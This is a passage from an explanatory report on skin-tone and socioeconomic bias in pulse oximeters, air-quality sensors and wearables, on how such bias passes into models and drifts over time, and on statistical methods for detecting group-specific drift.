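The gaps may be smaller at home than in intensive care, because critically ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which earlier research found to increase the bias. Only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or lower, so the miss rates are based on much less of the data than the average offsets are.

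Not every oximeter has this bias. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) compared 34 oximeters on healthy adults whose oxygen levels researchers lowered under controlled conditions. Only 11 had a more positive bias in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. The five English models may be among the worse ones, or illness may have exaggerated their bias. The laboratory groups were small. A group of 24 could include as few as six people with dark skin, and 18 of the 34 oximeters could pass or fail depending on which participants the analysis included. The results are good evidence that manufacturers can avoid the bias, but weak evidence about any particular model.

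### Testing rules for oximeters

The current international standard for oximeters requires readings from only ten people, has no skin tone requirement, and uses root-mean-square error to measure accuracy. An offset that doubles the number of missed cases can barely change this error, as the example above suggests. The standard is under revision, and the US FDA published stricter draft guidance in January 2025.

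The draft recommends testing on at least 150 people with a diverse range of skin tones and checking how the bias varies across skin tones. It is not yet in force. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) page marks it "Not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that finalizing it was a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027.

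The comparison of 34 oximeters applied both old and expected criteria to groups of 24 people:

| Criteria | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|
| International standard of 2017 | 28 of 34 |
| FDA guidance of 2013 | 22 of 34 |
| Expected international standard | 21 of 34 |
| Expected FDA criteria | 1 of 34 |

The last figure probably overstates how hard the FDA test would be to pass, because more oximeters passed when the groups were larger, and the draft's groups would be at least six times as large. Martin and colleagues worry that the test would be too lenient. In the range of saturations they studied, the draft would allow a difference in bias of 1.5 points across a wide span of skin tones. That is about the largest difference they found, and it came with large gaps in missed cases between skin tones. A limit on the miss rate would address the harm more directly, but testing it would require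 many more readings near the alarm level.

Even a final version would not be binding, and manufacturers have often ignored the 2013 guidance, which recommended testing on people with diverse skin tones. According to Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias*, researchers searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour and found at least one in only 25% of the summaries since 2016, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A summary can omit a test the manufacturer ran, so these figures measure reporting more than testing.

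### Missing and silent air sensors

Most PurpleAir sensors belong to private owners, so the network is densest where people can afford a sensor and want one. *Socioeconomic Disparities of Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors in California, 2017–2020* (Sun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2022) compared the network with social and pollution data for California's census tracts. There were fewer sensors in tracts that were poorer, had more particle pollution, or had larger shares of racial and ethnic minorities. A large proportion of the sensors were out of operation at any given time, especially in disadvantaged communities.

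The network grew rapidly during the 2020 wildfires, but this did not close the gap. UC Irvine's *UCI researchers find fewer low-cost air pollution sensors in disadvantaged communities* (2022) quotes Jun Wu, one of the researchers, as saying that concerned citizens had set up most of the sensors and public agencies very few. Wu and colleagues want agencies to pair sensor purchases with regular maintenance.

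A sensor that has stopped reporting is a different problem from an inaccurate one. Its fan may have worn out, but it may also have lost its internet connection or no longer have an owner. The California results therefore show unequal upkeep and unequal data, but provide little evidence on whether the working sensors in poorer areas are less accurate.

Coverage is even more uneven between states. Chung and Rohr counted 7,138 public outdoor sensors in California and 10 in Mississippi. California has about 13 times as many people but over 700 times as many sensors. Very few sensors nationwide had both three years of data and at least 75% of the expected measurements, which Chung and Rohr attribute partly to the lack of standard maintenance.

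Frequent checks and prompt repairs seem to make sensor data more complete. *Four-year community-wide PM2.5 exposure characterization using a low-cost sensor network* describes a project in a rural valley where software checked the data daily and students and residents were available to fix problems. Its data were more complete than those of an earlier project in Southern California, where the outdoor sensor data were only 54% complete. The researchers credit the daily checks and the volunteers, though the two projects also differed in climate and setting. A community without a nearby university might struggle to find such a team.

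The imbalance remains when official monitors are counted too. EDGI's *Who Knows What’s in Our Air?* reports that about 20% of American air monitors, across all networks, are in disadvantaged tracts, which make up 38.5% of all tracts. Eos' *EPA air monitoring network misses 2.8 million Americans in pollution hot spots* describes a study of the official network alone. The hot spots that the study identified had higher percentages of people of colour and low-income residents than the population as a whole, whether or not the network captured them.

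### When more sensors give worse information

More sensors may not give people better information, because each sensor adds its own errors and the people who rely on it may live some distance away. Considine, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Use of Low-Cost Sensors to Increase Accuracy and Equity*, simulated both effects in California. They divided the state into 475,772 one-kilometre squares and treated an existing model's daily PM2.5 estimates for 2016 as the true values. Each resident saw the reading from the nearest instrument, which was either one of 154 EPA monitors, assumed to be error-free, or a low-cost sensor.

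One set of simulations placed low-cost sensors at all 4,343 real PurpleAir locations and gave them different kinds of error. The high-poverty areas in the table are the 20% with the most poverty. A day counts as unhealthy if the official air-quality index is high enough to trigger a warning for sensitive groups.

| Low-cost sensors | Average error, everyone (µg/m³) | Average error, high-poverty areas (µg/m³) | Unhealthy days shown as healthy, everyone | Unhealthy days shown as healthy, high-poverty areas |
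|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 1.28 | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| No sensor error | 0.79 | 0.81 | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Moderate error, same on clean and dirty days | 1.33 | 1.31 | 16.3% | 11.4% |
| Small error that grows with pollution | 1.10 | 1.13 | 20.1% | 16.0% |
| Larger error that grows with pollution | 1.85 | 1.94 | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| Errors of real PurpleAir sensors after EPA's correction | 2.45 | 2.54 | 27.1% | 24.2% |

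With EPA monitors alone, high-poverty areas had slightly better information than the state as a whole, partly because their residents lived closer to a monitor (an average of 8.7 km away, versus 10.1 km). Adding perfect low-cost sensors reduced the average error for everyone, but by less in high-poverty areas. The average error in those areas went from 0.18 µg/m³ below the state's to 0.02 µg/m³ above it, because the new sensors were mostly in richer places.

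More unhealthy days went unreported even when the added sensors were perfectly accurate. Considine and colleagues explain that PurpleAir locations have cleaner air than the state average and that air quality varies over short distances. A resident beside a busy road might previously have seen a reading from a monitor in a similarly polluted district. If the nearest instrument is now a sensor in a cleaner suburb, its reading would understate the pollution by the road.

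Realistic sensor errors made the information worse for both groups on both measures. Errors that grow with pollution are particularly harmful because they are largest on the days when people most need a warning. They are also larger in high-poverty areas, where the air is dirtier.

In every row, a smaller share of unhealthy days went unreported in high-poverty areas, but those areas also have far more unhealthy days. If a poor district has 20 such days a year and the state average is 10, the shares in the last row give about 4.8 unreported days in the district, against a state average of 2.7. The percentages alone would make the district look better served, even though its residents breathed unhealthy air without a warning on more days.

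Better placement helped in some cases. With sensors at all 7,548 public schools and small errors unrelated to pollution, fewer unhealthy days went unreported than with EPA monitors alone. With moderate errors of the same kind, about as many went unreported as without the sensors (11.8% compared with 11.4%). Of the strategies for placing additional sensors, favouring disadvantaged and polluted areas left high-poverty areas with the fewest missed unhealthy days. But a sensor beside a factory measures the air there, and residents a few kilometres away may take the reading to describe their own air.

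Some of the simulation's assumptions probably favour the EPA monitors. It treated them as error-free and took its true pollution levels from a model trained on such monitors, which may miss fine local differences. A real map could also average nearby sensors instead of showing each person a single reading. Averaging four would halve their independent errors but wouldn't remove an error they share. The results are a reason not to simply add readings to a map, but they don't show how much a better map could gain from the same sensors. The simulations also left out drift.

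### Watches and phones

Wrist-worn heart-rate monitors usually shine green light into the skin and measure how the reflection changes with each pulse. Melanin absorbs green light strongly, so less of the signal returns from darker skin. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, compared watches from Apple, Fitbit, Garmin and Samsung with a chest strap while 58 people cycled. (The Fitzpatrick scale runs from I, the lightest skin, to VI, the darkest.)

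The Apple and Garmin watches had smaller average errors than the Fitbit and Samsung watches. Errors also varied more among people with type V skin and people with a higher body mass index. The difference between brands is the firmer result, because every participant wore all four watches. Only four people had type V skin and nobody had type VI, so the study can't give a reliable estimate for dark skin. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, describe the results of earlier research as mixed.

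Body size may affect signal quality more than skin tone does. Kostrna and colleagues cite simulations in which signal quality fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin types, and by more than 60% between people of normal weight and people with severe obesity. A study that compares skin tones without recording body size could attribute an effect of body size to skin tone.

Cheap devices don't always measure worse than expensive ones. *Population analysis of mortality risk* reports that, in earlier work by the same team, data from motion sensors in cheap phones worked as well for analyzing walking as data from expensive medical devices. Accelerometers also don't need light to pass through skin, which removes one cause of unequal readings.

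### How a model inherits unequal readings

Other software uses heart-rate readings to estimate calories burned, sleep stages and the risk of heart disease, so an error in the wrist reading can affect all of these estimates. A learned model can correct part of the error, but it works best for the people who are most common in its training data.

Suppose each reading is the true value plus an offset b_g that depends on the person's group, and an engineer fits one straight line to everybody. If the groups have the same average true value, the average prediction error for group g is

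w · (b_g − b̄)

where w is the weight on the reading and b̄ is the average offset in the training data. Let one group make up 10% of the data and have an offset of 1.5, while everyone else has none. Then b̄ is 0.15. The small group keeps an average error of 1.35w, nine-tenths of what it would have without any correction, and the others get an error of −0.15w. A test on the whole population would show an average error of zero.

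This assumes that the labels are correct. Sometimes the faulty sensor also supplies the labels, for example if a hospital trains a model to predict "low oxygen" and defines low oxygen by an oximeter reading. If the oximeter misses a patient's low oxygen, the patient is recorded as healthy. The model learns that patients with dark skin rarely have low oxygen, and a test against the same labels counts its errors as correct. The measured fairness gap could be zero even if the true gap was large, and only blood samples would reveal it.

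A pollution model trained on PurpleAir data learns mostly from richer, cleaner neighbourhoods, where most of the sensors are, and has to extrapolate to the rest. Its accuracy on a random sample of sensors is weak evidence of its accuracy in a district that has none.

### When group or device information helps

Adding skin tone or device model as an input lets a program learn a separate correction for each group. This works if the labels come from a trusted instrument and each group has enough labelled people. With n people in a group, whose individual offsets vary around the group's average b with a standard deviation of s, estimating b from them leaves an average squared error of s²/n. Ignoring it leaves b². The correction is therefore worthwhile when

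n > s² / b²

If the offset is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 2, the engineer needs more than 16 people, so the four people with type V skin in the watch study would be too few.

Correcting oximeter readings for skin tone without knowing the device model can do harm. If 11 of 34 oximeters read higher on dark skin, subtracting one point from every reading on dark skin would help on some devices and create false alarms on others. The program needs both the skin tone and the device model, and enough data for each combination. Ethnicity is a poor substitute for measured skin tone, because people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin tones.

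Extra information cannot repair noisy readings either, and it may increase the number of missed cases. Suppose one group's readings are as noisy as those in Choi's air-sensor example, where the true values and the noise each have a variance of 1 and the best weight on a reading is 0.5. A model fitted to everyone might use 0.7. Telling the model which group a reading comes from lets it use 0.5 for this group, which lowers the group's average squared error from 0.58 to 0.50. But if the alarm sounds at an estimate of 1.5, a person with a true value of 2 now has a 16% chance of triggering it, down from 44%, because the smaller weight lowers high estimates. An engineer who adds group information therefore also has to reset the alarm. In this example, lowering the alarm level to 1.07 for the noisy group would restore the same alarms as before, and only a better sensor could reduce missed cases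 without adding false alarms.

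## Does drift widen the gaps between groups, and do monitors notice?

Fairness drift is a change in a fairness gap after deployment. For example, a monitor may serve two groups equally well at first and unequally three years later. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe fairness drift as performance drifting by different amounts in different groups.

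Sometimes drift affects only one group's devices or surroundings. PurpleAir readings, for example, seem to fall fastest in hot, humid places, so residents there may get readings that understate their pollution by more each year.

Unequal maintenance widens a gap even if every sensor ages at the same rate. Wear is the most common reason for drift in cheap air sensors, according to *Low-Cost Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring and Sensor Calibration* (2019), and the traditional remedy is maintenance. If the offset grows by 1 µg/m³ a year and each service resets it to zero, a district that services its sensors every year has an average offset of 0.5 µg/m³, while one that services them every four years averages 2 µg/m³.

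The mix of users can also change. Developers usually train fall detectors on simulated falls by young people, and then elderly people wear them. Davis, Walsh and Matheny report figures for a hospital model that predicts suicidal behaviour. In the model's first year, the hospital had to screen about 19 patients to find one true case. When the hospital applied the model to a much broader population, the number rose to 136, although it was still only 22 among the original kind of patient.

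Identical drift can widen a gap if the groups start with different average errors. In the earlier oximeter example, readings were right on average for light skin and 1 point too high for dark skin. Among patients with a true saturation of 92%, the device therefore missed 16% of those with light skin and 31% of those with dark skin. If every reading drifts up by another point, it misses 31% and 50%, and the gap grows from 15 to 19 percentage points. If every reading drifts down by a point, the gap shrinks to 9 points, but both groups get more false alarms.

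Few studies seem to have measured fairness drift in sensing systems directly. *(Un)fair devices* warns that ageing, temperature and humidity could make sensors less accurate for certain regions or groups, but it gives no measured case. It screened 957 papers from a leading journal on mobile and wearable devices and found that only 89 compared performance between groups. Of the American air-sensor studies, one found that drift differs between climates, and another found that sensors in disadvantaged Californian communities are more often out of operation. Neither result shows how accuracy changed over time in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

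### Ten years of surgical records

Hospital records offer more detailed evidence. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models across 1,739,666 operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The models predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The team trained them on records from 2013 and measured their performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with White patients and women with men.

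Each model ran in two versions, one fixed and one updated. ADWIN monitored the updated version's calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual rates) across all patients together. When calibration worsened, a program adjusted the probabilities, which happened twice for the death model, four times for the pneumonia model and six times for the readmission model.

| Measure and groups compared | Gap without updates | Gap with updates |
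|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

The calibration gap between men and women for pneumonia narrowed because the model's probabilities got worse for men and stayed about as good for women. Updating the model repaired the probabilities for men, which left a wider gap than in the model without updates, so the model without updates looks fairer if judged only by that gap.

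As with the oximeters, which group seems worse off depends on the measure. On test data from 2013, the pneumonia model's accuracy was 9 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the share of pneumonia cases it caught was 18 points lower for women (with so few cases, the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 34 points). Most patients don't get pneumonia, so accuracy mainly reflects how seldom the model raises a false alarm.

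Davis and colleagues tested many trends at a strict 1% significance level but did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

The study used no sensor streams, and the sizes and directions of the gaps it found don't carry over to oximeters or air sensors. They probably reflect changes in surgery, patients and record-keeping, including those of the pandemic. The hospitals also learned each patient's outcome within about a month, whereas the correct value for a field sensor's reading may never be known. The risk of updating a model for everyone together does carry over. Men had 91% of the operations, so prediction errors for men dominated the adjustments. A correction fitted to a whole sensor network would likewise favour the places with the most sensors.

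### Why an overall monitor misses the harm

Suppose a system has had an error rate of 10% for everyone. An operator checks 1,000 new readings, of which 100 come from a small group whose error rate has doubled to 20%. The overall error rate is now

0.9 · 10% + 0.1 · 20% = 11%

The standard error of a 10% rate over 1,000 readings is √(0.1 · 0.9 / 1000), or 0.95 percentage points, so the overall rise is about one standard error, and few operators would investigate it. For the group's own 100 readings, the standard error is 3 points, so a rise of 10 points is about 3.3 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the change about 90% of the time using the group's readings alone, and about 28% of the time using all the readings.

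If the group supplies a share s of the readings, the overall monitor needs 1/s times as many readings to give equally strong evidence, which here means 10,000. Even that many won't help if the error rate on the other readings falls from 10% to 8.9% at the same time, because the overall rate then stays at 10%.

The obvious remedy is to test every group, but each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. With the Bonferroni correction, the operator has to demand a larger rise as the number of groups grows. The table assumes that each group has 100 readings and that one group's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%:

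| Groups tested | Rise needed for an alarm (percentage points) | Chance of detecting the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 72% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | 34% |

Smaller groups are harder still. With 25 readings, the chance of detection is about 51% even if the operator tests no other group.

### Following a gap over time

An operator can also run a CUSUM on the gap between groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested this in *KAISEN* on three simulated populations with 16 diseases each. They compared patients with public or no insurance, about 30% of the total, with commercially insured patients. The gap was the larger of the differences in detection rate and false-alarm rate, and each measurement covered 1,200 patients. At the middle of three alarm thresholds, the CUSUM caught 40 of 48 simulated shifts after a mean delay of 2.5 measurements, or about 3,000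 patients, and raised 27 false alarms.

All 27 false alarms came from one population, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that an alarm threshold tuned on one population does not transfer to another.

A poorly measured baseline probably explains much of this. The monitor seems to have set its baseline from only eight measurements, so the baseline is uncertain by about a third of the gap's standard deviation. The CUSUM's allowance was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a baseline that is a third of a standard deviation too low would make the running total climb steadily even without drift.

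A CUSUM can also miss a gap that passes its limit only briefly. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), one model's gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13 in a simulated shift, above the conventional limit of 0.1, but too little excess accumulated in the time available to trigger an alarm.

### Finding the affected group

Salazar, Gama and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift*, define group-specific concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and answers for one group, s, but not for the others:

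P_new(y | x, s) ≠ P_old(y | x, s)

A firmware update that adds an offset to one brand of watch would cause it among the people who own that brand.

Salazar and colleagues studied such drift in federated learning, in which several organisations or devices train shared models without pooling their data. In their method, FairFedDrift, each participant measures the existing models' error separately for each group. If every model's error has risen by more than a set limit for at least one group, the participant starts a new model. An older method, FedDrift, applies a similar test to the total error.

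One test used handwritten digit recognition, with colour-inverted images as the minority group. The drift swapped the labels of two digits for that group only. With one minority image for every ten others, accuracy for the minority averaged 84% of the majority's with a single model for everyone, 86% with FedDrift and 92% with FairFedDrift. Overall accuracy was between 94% and 95% in all three cases. When the minority was half as large as the majority, the drift was also visible in the total error.

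The advantage was smaller on census data, where the two drift methods scored 90% and 91%, and FedDrift did better on a measure based on detection rates. All the drift was artificial, and the method works only if participants have labels and know each person's group.

Often nobody knows in advance which group to watch. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, present a search method called DriftInspector, which works in four steps:

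1. List every combination of recorded traits that covers at least a set share of the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. (The tests used 1%.)
2. Measure the model's accuracy for each of these groups in a reference period and in a recent one.
3. Divide each change in accuracy by its standard error.
4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds 5 for any group.

For 48,842 census records, the list contained 192,099 overlapping groups. Testing each at the 5% level without a correction would produce about 9,600 false alarms per comparison. The Bonferroni correction would raise the cut-off to about five standard errors, close to the value that worked best for small groups in the experiments.

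To test the method, the researchers flipped the labels of some census records in a randomly chosen group. They also blurred celebrity portraits, again in one group at a time.

| Detector | Census: drifts missed | Census: false alarms | Portraits: drifts missed | Portraits: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| ADWIN, all data together | 45.4% | 0% | 24.3% | 0% |
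| Page-Hinkley, all data together | 26.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |

When the drifting group made up a tenth or more of the data, the overall detectors were nearly perfect too. This is consistent with the example of 1,000 readings because the drift in these tests could be far larger. In one portrait test, blurring changed the model's accuracy for a group by 62 percentage points, much more than sensor drift usually does at first. A change of that size in a tenth of 1,000 readings would move the overall error rate by about six points, or more than six standard errors.

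DriftInspector's ranking of groups that may have drifted also needs interpretation. In that portrait test, the group that the researchers had altered ranked 17th, behind many of its own subsets. The method was less reliable on one of the four simulated datasets in which drift affected everyone, raising false alarms there in 45% of the runs without drift. It also needs labeled data, which most field sensors don't provide.

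*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that tests whether any group above a minimum size has lost more performance than a set tolerance, instead of testing groups one by one. It runs this test separately for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, then looks for the variables that explain the loss. Detecting that such a group exists takes less data than identifying exactly who belongs to it. An expert has to choose the minimum size and the tolerance in advance, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) likewise recommends setting the minimum size on clinical grounds.

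### Comparing predictions without labels

When labels are missing, a monitor can still compare the predictions that each group receives. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, sort each group's predictions from lowest to highest and divide them into bins that each hold an equal share of the group. For each bin b, the program calculates

D_b = average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2

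and raises an alarm if the difference passes a set limit.

They demonstrated it on a made-up salary model with 20,000 simulated job seekers a day, using a single bin. On the second day, a simulated software fault recorded every woman's postgraduate degree as an ordinary one. The average difference between women and men went from $156 to −$8,677, then returned to its usual range once the fault was gone. Of two common checks that compare the shares of women and men above a salary cut-off, one missed the fault at all three cut-offs tried, and the other detected it at only one.

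However, the published figure doesn't match the set-up. A fifth of the job seekers had a postgraduate degree, which the model valued at $20,000, so the fault should have lowered women's average by about $4,000. That difference would probably still stand out among 20,000 people, but the demonstration is a single simulated case. For most of the project, two of the three researchers worked for Fiddler Labs, which sells monitoring software.

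For sensors, the main difficulty is that the true values can differ between groups. If a factory opens in one district, pollution estimates there rise relative to those next door, and the program flags a real change as unfairness. FairCanary's optional repair would then do harm by showing residents beside the factory the cleaner district's readings, because it replaces each score in the disadvantaged group with the score of the same rank in the other group. Ghosh and colleagues justify this repair only where bias is known to exist and is the only reasonable explanation for the difference.

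### Objections to monitoring by group

Operators often don't know who belongs to which group, and people may have good reasons not to tell them. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out that evaluating a system by group can harm the people whose data is used. Only about one in ten of the papers in *(Un)fair devices* reported participants' race, and in those that did, 89% of participants were White.

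Guessing people's group membership makes drift harder to detect. If only half the people a program assigns to a group belong to it, and drift doesn't affect the rest, a rise of 10 percentage points looks like a rise of 5. Detecting it then takes about four times as many readings.

Grouping by a sensor's model, firmware version, age and site is often easier than grouping by people's race or health. These records are usually less sensitive, and they are closer to the causes of sensor drift. An operator could use them to discover that one district's sensors have gone without service for years, but not to detect an oximeter's bias against dark skin.

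Chance alone can also produce gaps between groups, especially when the groups are small. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of real cases in each of two districts. With 100 cases from each, the measured gap, ignoring its direction, averages 4.5 percentage points. If sensors in one district stop reporting and only 25 cases remain there, the average rises to 7.1 points. On a chart of the gap, fairness would appear to get worse even though the remaining sensors work as well as before. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing each test result with the smallest gap the test could have detected, since "no significant gap" may only mean that there were too few cases.

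Equal error rates also don't always mean that a model is fair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently in groups whose health or circumstances differ.

If an unbiased oximeter's readings have a standard deviation of 2 points and its alarm sounds at 94% or lower, it misses 16% of cases with a true saturation of 92% and almost none at 88%. If all the cases in one group are at 92%, while those in another are split evenly between 92% and 88%, the miss rates are 16% and 8%, although the device is equally accurate for both groups. If the severity of illness later changes, the gap changes too, even without sensor drift. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting such comparisons to allow for differences between the groups. For oximeters,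 comparing patients at the same true saturation would remove this gap.

Different standards of fairness can also conflict. If a condition is more common in one group, a model whose probabilities are right for each group will generally have unequal rates of missed cases or false alarms. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, recalibrating the model by group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but reduced the gap in error rates in only 19. Setting a separate alarm threshold for each group reduced that gap in all 48 runs, but a hospital using this method would need to know each patient's group when it makes a prediction.

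The operator therefore has to decide which errors matter most before choosing what to monitor. With a home oximeter, a missed case may be fatal, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary phone call, so each group's rate of missed cases is the most important to monitor.
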